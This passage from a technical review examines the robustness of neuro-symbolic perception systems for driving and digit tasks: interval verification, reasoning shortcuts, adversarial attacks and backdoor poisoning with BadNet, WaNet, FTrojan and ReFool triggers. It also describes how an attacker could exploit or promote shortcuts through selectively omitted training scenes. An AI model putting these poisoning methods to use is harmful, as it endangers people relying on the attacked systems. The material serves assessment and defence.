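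Random noise can also separate a model's explanations from its behavior. *Lost in Fog* (2026) added noise to the images given to driving models that explain their decisions in words. Under severe noise, the planned path failed while the explanations stayed coherent. An alarm triggered by changes in wording caught 78.7% of unsafe events under mild noise and 63.3% under severe noise, while its false alarm rate rose from 4.1% to 27.1%. The alarm compared each explanation with the one for the clean image, which a vehicle on the road would not have.

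A monitor that misses some dangers can be acceptable if faults are random and the miss rate is known. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned controllers for mobile networks, argues that this reasoning fails against an attacker. The paper constructs two sequences of events that produce identical measurements, so no error rate describes the monitor's failure. The same problem applies to the driving rules. If an image with a hidden red light produces the same four numbers as an empty street, the program must give both the same score, however good its rules are.

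A fallback doesn't protect against a disturbed camera image if it relies on the same camera. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the permission to act and the assumptions behind the fallback. It recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually. Adding a sensor that the attacker can't reach would help more than applying another rule to the same image.

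### Proving how far the score can move

Testing with known attacks can't rule out an attack that nobody has tried. Manginas and colleagues instead try to prove that no sufficiently small change to a given image can push the score below 0.5. Their method has three steps:

1. Translate the rules into a circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, a step called knowledge compilation, and then replace each AND with multiplication, each OR with addition and each NOT with subtraction from 1.
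2. Attach this arithmetic circuit to the outputs of the networks, so that one large calculation runs from the image to the score.
3. Replace each pixel value with the interval it could lie in after the attack, and carry the intervals through every operation.

Because the rules are now ordinary arithmetic, existing software for verifying neural networks can handle the whole system.

An example with made-up intervals shows the last part of the calculation. Suppose the networks' outputs can range from 0.7 to 0.9 for "car in front", 0.5 to 0.7 for "red light", 0.6 to 0.8 for "brake" and 0.2 to 0.4 for "accelerate". Then "no car" lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and "no red light" between 0.3 and 0.5. Their product lies between 0.03 and 0.15. Multiplying by "accelerate" gives 0.006 to 0.06, and adding "brake" gives a score between 0.606 and 0.860. The lower end is above 0.5, so no change within these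 limits can make the score fail.

The true range is narrower, from 0.612 to 0.830. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest value for braking, 0.6, with the lowest for accelerating, 0.2, although the two must sum to 1. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* calls this the dependency problem and notes that the excess width can become unmanageable as the number of layers grows. In principle, interval arithmetic never certifies an image that can fail, but it may reject one that can't.

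### Why the exact calculation is hard

An exact answer would avoid this waste, but finding it takes a lot of computation. When each output has its own range, the highest and lowest scores always occur where every output is at one end of its range. Four outputs have 16 such combinations, and 30 outputs have more than a billion. For each combination, the reasoner must add up the probabilities of all the situations that satisfy the rules, and the number of possible situations doubles with every added concept.

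Complexity theory calls this mixture of searching and counting NP<sup>#P</sup>. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and #P is a class of problems that ask how many solutions there are. NP<sup>#P</sup> describes a search that may consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers counting questions instantly. Manginas and colleagues showed that the exact calculation is at least as hard as any problem in that class. The later conference version of the paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), shows that a yes-or-no form of the core problem is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, an equivalent class, which means that it is at least as hard as any problem in the class but no harder than the class itself.

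Compiling the rules means the counting is done only once, in advance, but the search must still be repeated for each image. These are worst-case results, and the driving rules are much easier. A higher probability of a car or a red light can only lower the score, and a higher probability of braking can only raise it, so the worst combination is obvious. The search becomes hard when a concept can raise or lower the score depending on the other concepts.

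### Results for digit sums and driving

Manginas and colleagues first tested the method on sums of handwritten digits, using a network that read single digits with 98% accuracy. They compared a version that used intervals for both the network and the rules with one that used intervals for the network and an exact solver for the rules. The table gives the share of sums that each version certified when every pixel value could change by up to 0.001.

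| Number of digits | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals throughout | 90.60% | 86.11% | 81.21% | 76.67% |
| Exact solver for the rules | 90.60% | 86.17% | 81.33% | 78.31% |

Using intervals reduced accuracy only slightly here and saved a lot of time. With five or six digits and input changes of up to 0.01, the version with the exact solver couldn't finish a single case in 72 hours. Marabou, an exact verification tool, took an average of 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

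Longer sums are harder to certify mostly because every digit matters and addition has no redundancy to absorb an error. If each digit independently had a 95.2% chance of withstanding the disturbance, all the digits would withstand it in 90.6% of two-digit sums and 78.2% of five-digit sums. These figures are very close to the results with the exact solver, so addition itself doesn't seem to make the network more fragile.

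The driving experiment used 3,143 frames from dashcam videos, a fifth of them for testing. The object detector was 97.2% accurate and the action selector 96.3%. When no pixel value could change by more than 0.00001, the method certified 96.82% of the test images. The share fell to 82.64% at 0.0001, 6.21% at 0.0005 and zero at 0.001. Each image took about 0.09 seconds.

These disturbances are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, and Mahmood and Elhamifar's attacks on other networks used changes four times as large. The intervals may be too wide, so the zero doesn't mean that an attack exists for every image. Manginas and colleagues expect that training networks to be easier to verify would substantially increase the size of the disturbances their method can handle. For now, the driving result is better evidence that the method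 runs on a realistic input than that the vehicle is safe.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate of this kind applies to one image and one limit on how much each pixel may change. A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, so it falls outside the limit. The test images were also favourable, because Manginas and colleagues selected frames that already obeyed the rules, with the vehicle either moving on a clear road or stopped for a red light or a stationary car. Computers also round numbers, and *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* warns that accumulated rounding errors can invalidate a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic.

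A more basic limit is that the certificate covers only the score. Suppose the detector misses a red light even without an attack. For every permitted change to the image, it gives both "red light" and "car in front" values between 0.05 and 0.15, while the action selector gives "brake" a value between 0.2 and 0.4 and "accelerate" a value between 0.6 and 0.8. Interval arithmetic gives a lowest possible score of 0.634, so the image gets a valid certificate even though the vehicle runs the red light on every image the certificate covers.

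The score also cannot show that a detector has swapped two concepts. A detector that confused "red light" with "car in front" would receive the same certificates as one that didn't. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a network swaps two digits and still satisfies every addition rule. To find such a fault, an assessor has to compare the detector's outputs with human labels for the lights and cars in the images.

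## Checking that the symbols mean what the rules assume

A detector can learn two concepts the wrong way round even if nobody attacks it. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so designers often train on the final answers alone, and the network may then learn a reasoning shortcut instead of the intended meanings. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) worked out when shortcuts can arise and how many a task allows.

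### A swap that the training data cannot reveal

Suppose a vehicle must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go. Its network detects red lights and pedestrians in camera images, but its designers train it using only the correct action for each image, without labels for either one. The network could then label every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light, and the vehicle would still take the right action in every scene.

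Now the manufacturer reuses the network in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | Swapped network reports | Original rule | Correct action in an emergency | Action with the swapped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go (correct) | go | go |
| Red light only | pedestrian only | stop (correct) | go | stop |
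| Pedestrian only | red light only | stop (correct) | stop | **go** |
| Both | both | stop (correct) | stop | stop |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though its rules are correct and its network had a perfect score. The fault also makes the system's explanations false from the start, because the original vehicle stops for a pedestrian but reports a red light as the reason.

### When the rules permit a wrong meaning

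Let $g$ be the true concepts in a scene, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that the network reports, and $\beta$ the rules, which turn concepts into an answer. The network fits the training data perfectly if $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$ for every combination $g$ in the data. A network with the intended concepts reports $g$ unchanged. Any other $\alpha$ that meets the condition is a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues count the possibilities with

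$$N = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\left[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\right]$$

The total includes the intended meaning, so a task has $N-1$ shortcuts of this kind. The formula assumes that each image determines its true concepts and that the rules give exactly one answer for them.

For the vehicle, "neither" is the only combination that leads to "go", so the network must report it correctly. It can report each of the three stopping combinations as any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible meanings. Only one of these is correct, so the task has 26 shortcuts, even if the training data cover every combination and contain no errors.

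The rules, the training data, the training objective and the network's architecture determine how large $N$ is. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the research since then, illustrates the effect of the rules with two concepts, each either 0 (no) or 1 (yes). If the answer is twice the first concept plus the second, every combination gives a different answer and no shortcut is possible. If the answer is "yes" whenever at least one concept is 1, three combinations give the same answer.

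Incomplete data can add shortcuts. Suppose the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every alternative reading. The network must then read 5 correctly to get 10, so it must also read 4 and 3 correctly to get 9 and 8, and 2 correctly to get 5.

A designer can also change the objective, for instance by penalizing the network when a second network can't rebuild the image from its concepts. This would rule out the reading above, which loses the difference between 5 and 2 by giving both the value 4, but not the swap of red lights and pedestrians, which loses no information.

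A network's architecture limits which meanings it can learn. If each reported concept can depend on only one true concept, the vehicle's 27 possible meanings shrink to 2, the correct one and the swap. If the "red light" output can also depend only on the traffic light, only the correct meaning remains. This restriction is easy to impose when digits are in separate images, but hard for a street scene, where one image contains everything.

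In an extreme case from Marra and colleagues, the designer provides no answers, only the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. A network can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

### How often trained systems learn the wrong meaning

The formula counts what a network could learn, so Marconato and colleagues also tested how often networks learn shortcuts in practice. They trained 30 near-optimal models of each of three types to add two digits, with every combination in the training data. Shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of those trained with Semantic Loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. No model learned a shortcut when the networks had to process each digit separately.

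That remedy was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In another test, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The models' F1 scores, out of 100, were between 85 and 99 for the sums but below 1 for the digits. An F1 score falls when a system misses true cases or reports false ones. No single remedy raised the digit score above 54. A combination of three, including labels for some concepts, raised it above 95 for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 47 for Semantic Loss.

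On BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 concepts and four actions, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Shortcuts do not explain all of the shortfall in the original concept score, because a network trained on the concept labels alone reached only 60.3.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) turned such tests into a public toolkit called rsbench. It includes SDD-OIA, a simulated driving task that Corallo and colleagues later used to test backdoors. Because software renders the scenes, a tester can choose which concepts appear in them and then change the rules. Under the ambulance rules, DeepProbLog's action score fell from 80 to 62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from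 82 to 72. A plain neural network's score fell further, from 93 to 47, while that of a network built on the pretrained vision model CLIP fell only from 90 to 81. Wrong concepts are therefore not a reason to prefer a plain network, because it can fail just as badly when the task changes and has no explicit concepts to inspect.

### Hybrid and neural models under the same attack

None of these tests involved an attacker. Richards and colleagues compared hybrid and neural models under attack, and one of their tasks produced a shortcut. They built the hybrids with Scallop and gave both models in each pair the same backbone, the layers that process the raw image or sound. The neural model learned its final step from data, while the hybrid used a program for that step.

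The tasks differ in how naturally a program fits them:

- In the two digit tasks, the program adds the digits in several images or counts how many are a 3 or a 4.
- CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The hybrid identifies them from 11 attributes such as "has wheels".
- For leaves, the concepts are shape, margin and texture.
- For single spoken words, the concepts are phonemes, the basic sounds of a language.
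- In Pathfinder, the model has to decide whether a path in the image connects two dots.

The attacker knew everything about each model, including the program, and altered every test input. In most image tasks, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.03. The limit was 0.007 for leaves, because 0.03 had destroyed all accuracy, and 0.001 for speech. The table shows the share of the original accuracy lost to the attack, so lower is better. Ranges cover hybrids that considered different numbers of proofs.

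| Task | Neural accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Neural loss under attack | Hybrid loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Sum of 3 digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6–6.7% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% |
| Count 3s and 4s, 2 images | 99.4% | 99.3% | 5.4% | 3.2–3.6% |
| Count 3s and 4s, 3 images | 98.8% | 98.7–98.9% | 10.0% | 4.5–5.0% |
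| Count 3s and 4s, 5 images | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Speech | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |
| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |

The hybrids were clearly more robust on the digit tasks. The sum of five digits exaggerates their advantage, because the neural model hardly worked on that task even without an attack. Counting 3s and 4s in five images is a fairer comparison. Both kinds of model were about 98% accurate without an attack, but under attack the neural model lost 31.4% of its accuracy and the hybrids lost at most 9.0%. Richards and colleagues attribute the gap to the hybrids' fixed arithmetic, since the neural model has to learn its arithmetic and an attacker can disrupt it.

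The hybrid's advantage also held with little training data. With only 5% of the training data for counting in three images, the attack removed 26.7% of the neural model's accuracy and 9.5% of the hybrid's.

On CIFAR-10, both models lost almost all their accuracy under attack. Multiplying each model's accuracy by the share that survived gives 2.2% for the neural model and between 1.9% and 4.1% for the hybrids, which doesn't support Richards and colleagues' claim that the neural model was still more accurate. The attribute rules may be part of the problem. They distinguish a cat from a dog only by its retractable claws, and an airplane from a car only by its wings, so one false attribute is enough to change the answer. By Chen and Zhao's formula, such rules can't correct even one error.

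For leaves and speech, the hybrids were easier to attack than the neural model. Under attack, their accuracy was between 18% and 26% on leaves, against 35% for the neural model, and between 11% and 16% on speech, against 29%. But when images were randomly damaged, for example by blur or noise, the leaf hybrids lost between 27.5% and 30.2% of their accuracy, and the neural model lost 30.2%. An assessor who tested only with damaged images would have rated the hybrids as equal or slightly better. This supports Corallo and colleagues' objection to inferring resistance to attack from resistance to noise.

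Restricting a trained hybrid to the single most probable proof changed the loss under attack by at most 0.4 percentage points. In these tests, passing less information across the interface offered no real protection, although it may give an attacker fewer numbers to adjust.

### The shortcut in Pathfinder

In the Pathfinder hybrid, a network was supposed to mark dots and connections so that the program could look for a path from one dot to the other. The network output a dot score for each of the 1,024 pixels and a connection score for each of the 1,984 possible connections between neighbouring pixels.

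Richards and colleagues plotted these outputs over the images and found that the marks had little to do with what the images showed. The network drew much the same circuit in the same place for every image, and switched a single dot on or off to produce the answer. In effect, the network classified the whole image itself, and the program only passed on the result.

Without an attack, the hybrid and the neural model were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. Under attack, the hybrid lost nearly all its accuracy, while the neural model lost 71.3%. Richards and colleagues conclude that models with shortcuts are more vulnerable even when they match others on accuracy.

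That general conclusion rests on one task, and the comparison doesn't isolate the shortcut as the cause. The leaf and speech hybrids were also easier to attack than their neural counterparts, and the paper reports no shortcut in either. The Pathfinder attack ran for only 10 steps, instead of the 100 or 200 used elsewhere, because the hybrid was slow to evaluate. More steps might have narrowed the gap, since the hybrid's accuracy could hardly fall further. A better test would attack two hybrids with the same rules and backbone, one of them trained with concept labels so that it learns the right meanings.

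### Exploiting a shortcut on purpose

The attack on Pathfinder was a standard one that changes pixels until the answer is wrong. The attacker didn't look for or use the shortcut. Corallo and colleagues say only that an attacker "could theoretically" exploit shortcuts, and Bortolotti and colleagues warn that rsbench might help someone design attacks that exploit or promote them, but neither paper tests such an attack.

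The idea is still plausible enough to go on an assessor's list. In the ambulance example, someone who knew about the swap wouldn't need to alter an image, because an ordinary pedestrian and an active emergency signal would produce the dangerous action. Promoting a shortcut might be harder to notice. If a data supplier left out the scenes that distinguish two concepts, the labels would still be correct, so an audit of them would find nothing wrong. It is unknown whether this would work reliably on a real system, since training might happen to find the right meaning anyway.

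### What each check costs

**Counting the alternative meanings** needs no trained model and no labels, so a designer can do it first. The rsbench tool countrss translates the rules and training examples into a logical formula whose solutions are the possible meanings, and a solver counts them. With complete training data, a rule that is true only when three bits are all 1 has 6 possible meanings, the number of ways to reorder three bits. A rule that checks whether the number of 1s is odd has 24 with complete training data and 192 with a single training example.

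The main limitation is computation, because the number of candidate meanings grows so fast with the number of concepts that countrss often has to approximate the count. To keep the problem manageable, it also assumes that each reported concept depends on only one true concept, so it would find the vehicle's swap but not the other 25 shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* provides a procedure for the simpler task of checking whether the rules leave exactly one meaning.

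According to the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, a count of 1 guarantees correct concepts in systems like DeepProbLog if the network fits the data perfectly, which real networks rarely do. The overview also reports a bound on the concept error for networks that read each digit separately, under rules that give a different answer for each input made of one repeated digit. This error is at most proportional to the $k$-th root of the answer error, where $k$ is the number of digits. Ignoring the constant, an answer error of 1% limits the concept error to about 10% for two digits, but only to about 40% for five.

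A count above 1 doesn't show which meaning a given network has learned. **Training several models and comparing their concepts** can help when there are no concept labels. If two models give equally good answers but assign different concepts to the same inputs, at least one has learned the wrong meaning. This takes several training runs instead of one, and matching concepts prove little, because all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

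**Labelling a sample of concepts** is the most direct check. A person marks the lights and pedestrians in some images, and the assessor tabulates the true concepts against the reported ones. In the vehicle, the swap would show up as red lights in the pedestrian column. If the reported concepts are correct for all of 300 randomly chosen images, the assessor can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

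However, a random sample can miss the scenes that reveal the swap, which are those with exactly one of the two concepts. If 2% of images show a pedestrian without a red light, 300 images will contain about six of them. It is better to choose such scenes deliberately, which requires knowing which concepts the rules treat alike. The concept collapse score in rsbench cannot replace the full table, because it measures how many possible concept combinations the network never uses, and a network that swaps two concepts uses them all.

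Labelling concepts for training costs more than labelling them for a check, and it adds another source of data that an attacker could poison. It also doesn't always work. On the incomplete digit task, labelling some of the concepts left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1 unless the designers combined it with other remedies. Pretrained vision-language models can supply concept labels without human annotators, but Marra and colleagues caution that the hybrid may inherit those models' errors about the concepts.

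**Testing concepts separately from answers** matters most when the assessor runs an attack. If an altered image makes the vehicle mistake a red light for a pedestrian, the vehicle still stops, and a test that checks only answers records a failed attack. The same image would wrongly stop an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights. The assessor should therefore measure the attack's success rate separately for concepts and answers, and repeat the test with any rules the operator may add later. This requires labelled concepts and access to the values that the neural network passes to the rules, which the supplier of a finished product may not provide.

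## Testing whether the rules stop a planted backdoor

An attacker who can tamper with training data can also corrupt the concepts by planting a backdoor. In a hybrid system that keeps using its program, the trigger has to produce a false concept from which the rules derive the attacker's answer. Corallo and colleagues tested how well this requirement protects the system.

### Four tasks and four triggers

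Corallo and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with plain networks that had the same image encoder, training data and training settings. The attacker added a trigger to 10% of the training images and changed their final labels, but could not alter the rules or the separate context. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

The four tasks differ in how tightly the rules restrict the answer:

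- In addition, the system reads one handwritten digit and adds a clean number from 0 to 9, which arrives separately.
- Multiplication works the same way, with a product instead of a sum.
- In the clothing task, the system names the garment in an image. It also receives the name of a second item, and the rules allow only garments that suit the same season as that item and cover a different part of the body.
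- The simulated driving task uses the 21 concepts and the action rules described earlier. All the concepts come from the image, so there is no clean context.

The triggers came from four published attacks. BadNet puts a fixed patch on the image, and WaNet warps the whole image slightly. FTrojan alters a few of the image's frequency components, which spreads a faint pattern across it. ReFool blends in a reflection, like one seen in a window.

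Each attack had a targeted and an untargeted form. In the targeted form, every poisoned example had the same false answer. In the untargeted form, each had the answer after the correct one in the list of possible answers.

On clean arithmetic inputs, the poisoned hybrids were still about 98% accurate or better.

### Calculating what the rules allow

Corallo and colleagues introduced a measure called reachability, the largest share of inputs that one fixed false concept can send to the attacker's chosen answer:

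$$\mathcal{R}(y_t) = \max_{z} \sum_{c} \pi(c)\,\mathbb{1}[\mathcal{K}(z,c) = y_t]$$

Here $y_t$ is the target answer, $z$ the false concept, $c$ the clean context and $\mathcal{K}$ the symbolic program. $\pi(c)$ is the share of eligible test inputs that have context $c$. For each concept, the sum is the share of these inputs on which the program would return the target. The maximum is the share for the concept that suits the attacker best. We can calculate this from the rules and the context distribution, without a poisoned model.

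In the multiplication task, suppose that the ten clean numbers are equally common.

- **Target 0** has a reachability of 1.0. If the trigger makes the network read every image as 0, the product is 0 whatever the clean number is.
- **Target 24** has a reachability of 0.1. The network could report 3, 4, 6 or 8, but each of these gives 24 with only one clean number (8, 6, 4 and 3 respectively). Having four suitable digits doesn't help, because the network has no access to the clean number and can't pick the digit that matches it.
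- **Target 13** has a reachability of 0, because no two numbers from 0 to 9 multiply to 13.

The table compares these values with the measured success rates. Targets 1 and 81 also have a reachability of about 0.1, because only 1 × 1 and 9 × 9 produce them.

| Target product | Reachability | Plain network, BadNet | Hybrid, BadNet | Hybrid, WaNet | Hybrid, ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.913 |
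| 1 | 0.1 | 0.801 | 0.082 | 0.011 | 0.047 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 0.807 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.088 |
| 81 | 0.1 | 0.801 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.036 |

The hybrid gave no protection against BadNet when the target was 0 and complete protection when it was 13. For target 13, the plain network's attack success rate of 0.599 has a standard deviation of 0.489 over five seeds, which is what three successful runs and two failures would produce. The 0.599 comes from the paper's table and conflicts with its text, which gives the plain network a rate of 0.84 or more for every attack on this target.

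When the task is addition, a fixed digit produces a given sum with only one clean number, so no target has a reachability much above 0.1. Attack success rates on the hybrid never exceeded 0.101, while BadNet, WaNet and ReFool reached between 0.840 and 0.999 on the plain network.

### Rules that allow more

The clothing rules are looser. A bag suits every season and no other item covers the same part of the body, so the rules accept "bag" in nine of the ten contexts and reject it only when the second item is also a bag. They accept "T-shirt" in only four contexts.

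| Target garment | Contexts that allow it | Reachability | Plain network, BadNet | Hybrid, BadNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 9 of 10 | 0.812 | 0.999 | 0.816 |
| Trousers | 9 of 10 | 0.810 | 0.999 | 0.815 |
| Ankle boot | 5 of 10 | 0.566 | 0.999 | 0.567 |
| T-shirt | 4 of 10 | 0.605 | 0.994 | 0.588 |

BadNet reached the calculated ceiling almost exactly and exceeded it by up to 0.005. The excess may come from averaging over runs with slightly different sets of eligible inputs.

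Reachability differs from the simple share of contexts because some contexts are more common than others. Trousers, sneakers and bags often appear as the second item, and all three are compatible with a T-shirt. An attacker who assumed all contexts were equally common would estimate 0.4 for the T-shirt instead of the measured 0.588, and would wrongly rank it behind the ankle boot. Corallo and colleagues treat this estimate as an approximate upper limit, but an assessor should not, because the T-shirt's measured value exceeds it.

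### Permitted and forbidden driving actions

In the driving task, the attacker controls the only image, so no clean information limits a false concept. Reachability is then 1 if at least one combination of concepts produces the target under the rules, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the success rate on the plain network first, then on the hybrid.

| Target action | BadNet | WaNet | FTrojan | ReFool |
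|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.979 / 0.973 | 0.512 / 0.585 | 0.858 / 0.913 | 0.913 / 0.913 |
| Stop | 0.979 / 0.984 | 0.523 / 0.475 | 0.909 / 0.913 | 0.936 / 0.931 |
| No action | 0.996 / 0.993 | 0.532 / 0.465 | 0.916 / 0.928 | 0.943 / 0.943 |
| Forward and stop | 0.997 / 0.000 | 0.422 / 0.000 | 0.934 / 0.000 | 0.939 / 0.000 |

The rules eliminated "forward and stop" but made little difference to the other targets. "No action" never occurs in the clean data, so the hybrid could have learned it only from the poisoned examples. Because the rules permit it, BadNet still produced it 99.3% of the time. Rules written to exclude contradictions won't exclude an unusual answer that the rule writers didn't think of.

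The blocked attack may also not matter much. A vehicle can't carry out "forward and stop" at once, and an attacker who wants a crash would choose "forward" at a red light. The hybrid was about as vulnerable to that attack as the plain network.

### Attacks that only need a wrong answer

The rules usually protect less against untargeted attacks, since a wrong answer can satisfy them as easily as a right one. The table gives the success rates of these attacks.

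| Task | Model | BadNet | WaNet | FTrojan | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Plain network | 0.984 | 0.556 | 0.000 | 0.820 |
| Addition | Hybrid | 0.926 | 0.864 | 0.000 | 0.832 |
| Multiplication | Plain network | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.000 | 0.912 |
| Multiplication | Hybrid | 0.516 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.127 |
| Clothing | Plain network | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.302 | 0.976 |
| Clothing | Hybrid | 0.783 | 0.738 | 0.199 | 0.763 |
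| Driving | Plain network | 0.946 | 0.441 | 0.851 | 0.832 |
| Driving | Hybrid | 0.957 | 0.429 | 0.849 | 0.815 |

On addition, WaNet worked better against the hybrid than against the plain network (0.864 against 0.556). The plain network's result varied widely between seeds (standard deviation 0.242), but a similar gap appeared when Corallo and colleagues tuned the attack on validation data. At the warp strength they eventually used, the attack's success rate was 0.847 against the hybrid and 0.502 against the plain network. Doubling the strength raised these rates to 0.881 and 0.858, almost closing the gap.

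A plausible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that the arithmetic makes a faint trigger easier to learn. If the digits are 5 and 8, the correct sum is 13 and the poisoned label is 14. With the 8 unchanged, the program can only produce 14 if the network reads the 5 as a 6. Training through the program therefore makes nearly every false sum teach the network to read the digit as one higher. The plain network doesn't have the program's arithmetic, so it must learn the shift from the sums alone.

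Multiplication was the clear exception, and Corallo and colleagues attribute the hybrid's advantage there to the large number of possible answers. The choice of false labels may matter just as much. If the false label is one higher than the correct product, then 4 × 6 gets the label 25, which no digit multiplied by 6 can give. Such labels fit the rules only when the clean number is 1. The hybrid may have resisted because the attack used impossible products as labels, and different false labels might have worked much better.

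The clothing rules also helped, although the paper treats multiplication as the only exception. The hybrid's attack success rates were 0.21 to 0.25 lower for BadNet, WaNet and ReFool, but the attacks still caused a wrong answer about three times in four.

### The encoder learns the trigger anyway

A low success rate could mean that the network never learned the trigger, or that it learned the trigger and the rules blocked the result. To find out which, Corallo and colleagues plotted the encoder's internal representations of clean and triggered images. In the hybrid, the triggered images were already starting to form a separate cluster with only 1% of the training data poisoned, earlier than in the plain network. The cluster tightened as they added more poisoned data.

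On addition, the attack's success rate against the hybrid stayed low. For the sum 13, increasing the poison from 1% to 5% raised the success rate from 0.060 to 0.101 against the hybrid and from 0.058 to 0.972 against the plain network.

The success rates for individual contexts are stronger evidence than plots of this kind. When the attacker's target was "T-shirt", the attack succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of inputs in each of the four contexts that allow that label and on none in the other six. If the network had learned the trigger poorly, the success rates in the permitted contexts would have been middling. The network evidently output "T-shirt" almost every time the trigger was present, and the rules rejected that answer in the forbidden contexts.

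The untargeted attack on addition gives similar evidence. The hybrid's answers to triggered images shifted by one place, as in the poisoned labels, and remained valid sums.

A backdoor that the current rules block is still in the weights, so a later rule change that permits the target could make it work without any further action by the attacker. Corallo and colleagues didn't test such a change, but an assessor should still repeat the backdoor tests after every update to the rules.

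### A blocked target can still mean a wrong answer

The targeted success rate counts only triggered inputs that produce the attacker's exact answer. Suppose a trigger always makes the multiplication system read a 4, the attacker wants 24, and images and clean numbers are evenly distributed. The attack succeeds only when the clean number is 6, which is one input in ten. But the system also multiplies by 4 on the other inputs, so its answer is wrong on 81% of triggered inputs, all except those where the image really shows a 4 or the clean number is 0.

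The rates for target 24 suggest that something like this happened. They were 0.137, 0.331, 0.367 and 0.144 with the clean numbers 3, 4, 6 and 8, and zero with all the others. The system can return 24 in those four cases only if it reads the image as 8, 6, 4 or 3, respectively. If the clean numbers are independent of the images, the rates can be added, so the system read about 98% of the triggered images as one of these four digits. On clean images the share would be about 40%.

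Even at a rate of 0.1, some of the other 90% of triggered inputs may therefore have produced different wrong answers. In a task where any error is dangerous, the assessor should also report how often the trigger changes a correct answer to any wrong one, even for targeted attacks. The paper doesn't give this figure for its targeted attacks, so it is unclear how often the hybrid made other errors when the target was 13 or "forward and stop".

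### Problems with the averages and the baseline

Corallo and colleagues conclude that hybrids are more robust on average, but the average depends on the mix of targets. Four of the five multiplication targets have a reachability of 0.1 or less, but an attacker can choose the fifth. Robustness against the worst target that would cause real harm is therefore more informative than the average.

The published comparison of reachability with measured success includes FTrojan in its averages. FTrojan failed on both arithmetic tasks in the plain network as well as the hybrid, so those failures are not evidence that the rules help. For the product 0, where reachability is 1.0, excluding FTrojan raises the average success from 0.766 to 0.958, so the prediction is more accurate than the published average suggests.

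For driving, the published averages for the three permitted targets range from 0.61 to 0.68, but the four individual rates for each target in the driving table average between 0.83 and 0.85. An assessor should use the individual rates, because the published averages make the hybrid look safer.

The FTrojan success rates on addition also seem inconsistent with the paper's definition of success, which excludes inputs whose correct answer is already the target. Under that definition, a failed attack should score near zero. In the hybrid, the rates were 0.009 for a target sum of 0, 0.101 for 9 and 0.058 for 13, and the plain network's were almost the same. These rates are very close to the 1%, 10% and 6% of digit pairs that have those sums without an attack.

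The breakdown by context also includes 1,033 inputs with a clean number of 0 when the target product is 0. Multiplying by 0 always gives 0, so these inputs already had the target answer and the definition should exclude them. The published arithmetic rates seem likely to include such inputs.

This matters for the small rates, but it makes little difference to a rate of 0.999 and none to the rate of 0.000 for the impossible product 13. BadNet's rate of 0.098 for the sum 9 in the hybrid is about what a clean model would score, and also about what a perfectly learned trigger could achieve under the rules, so that rate alone can't show whether the model learned the trigger.

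### When reachability is not a safe limit

Corallo and colleagues call reachability an upper bound for any attack, but their proof assumes that a trigger forces the same concept on every input. In their own untargeted experiments, a network learned a trigger that made it classify each digit as the next one, so a trigger's effect can depend on the image.

An attacker gains almost nothing from such a trigger if the context is unrelated to the image, because whatever digit the network outputs, about one clean number in ten combines with it to give 24. But the bound can fail badly when the image and context are related.

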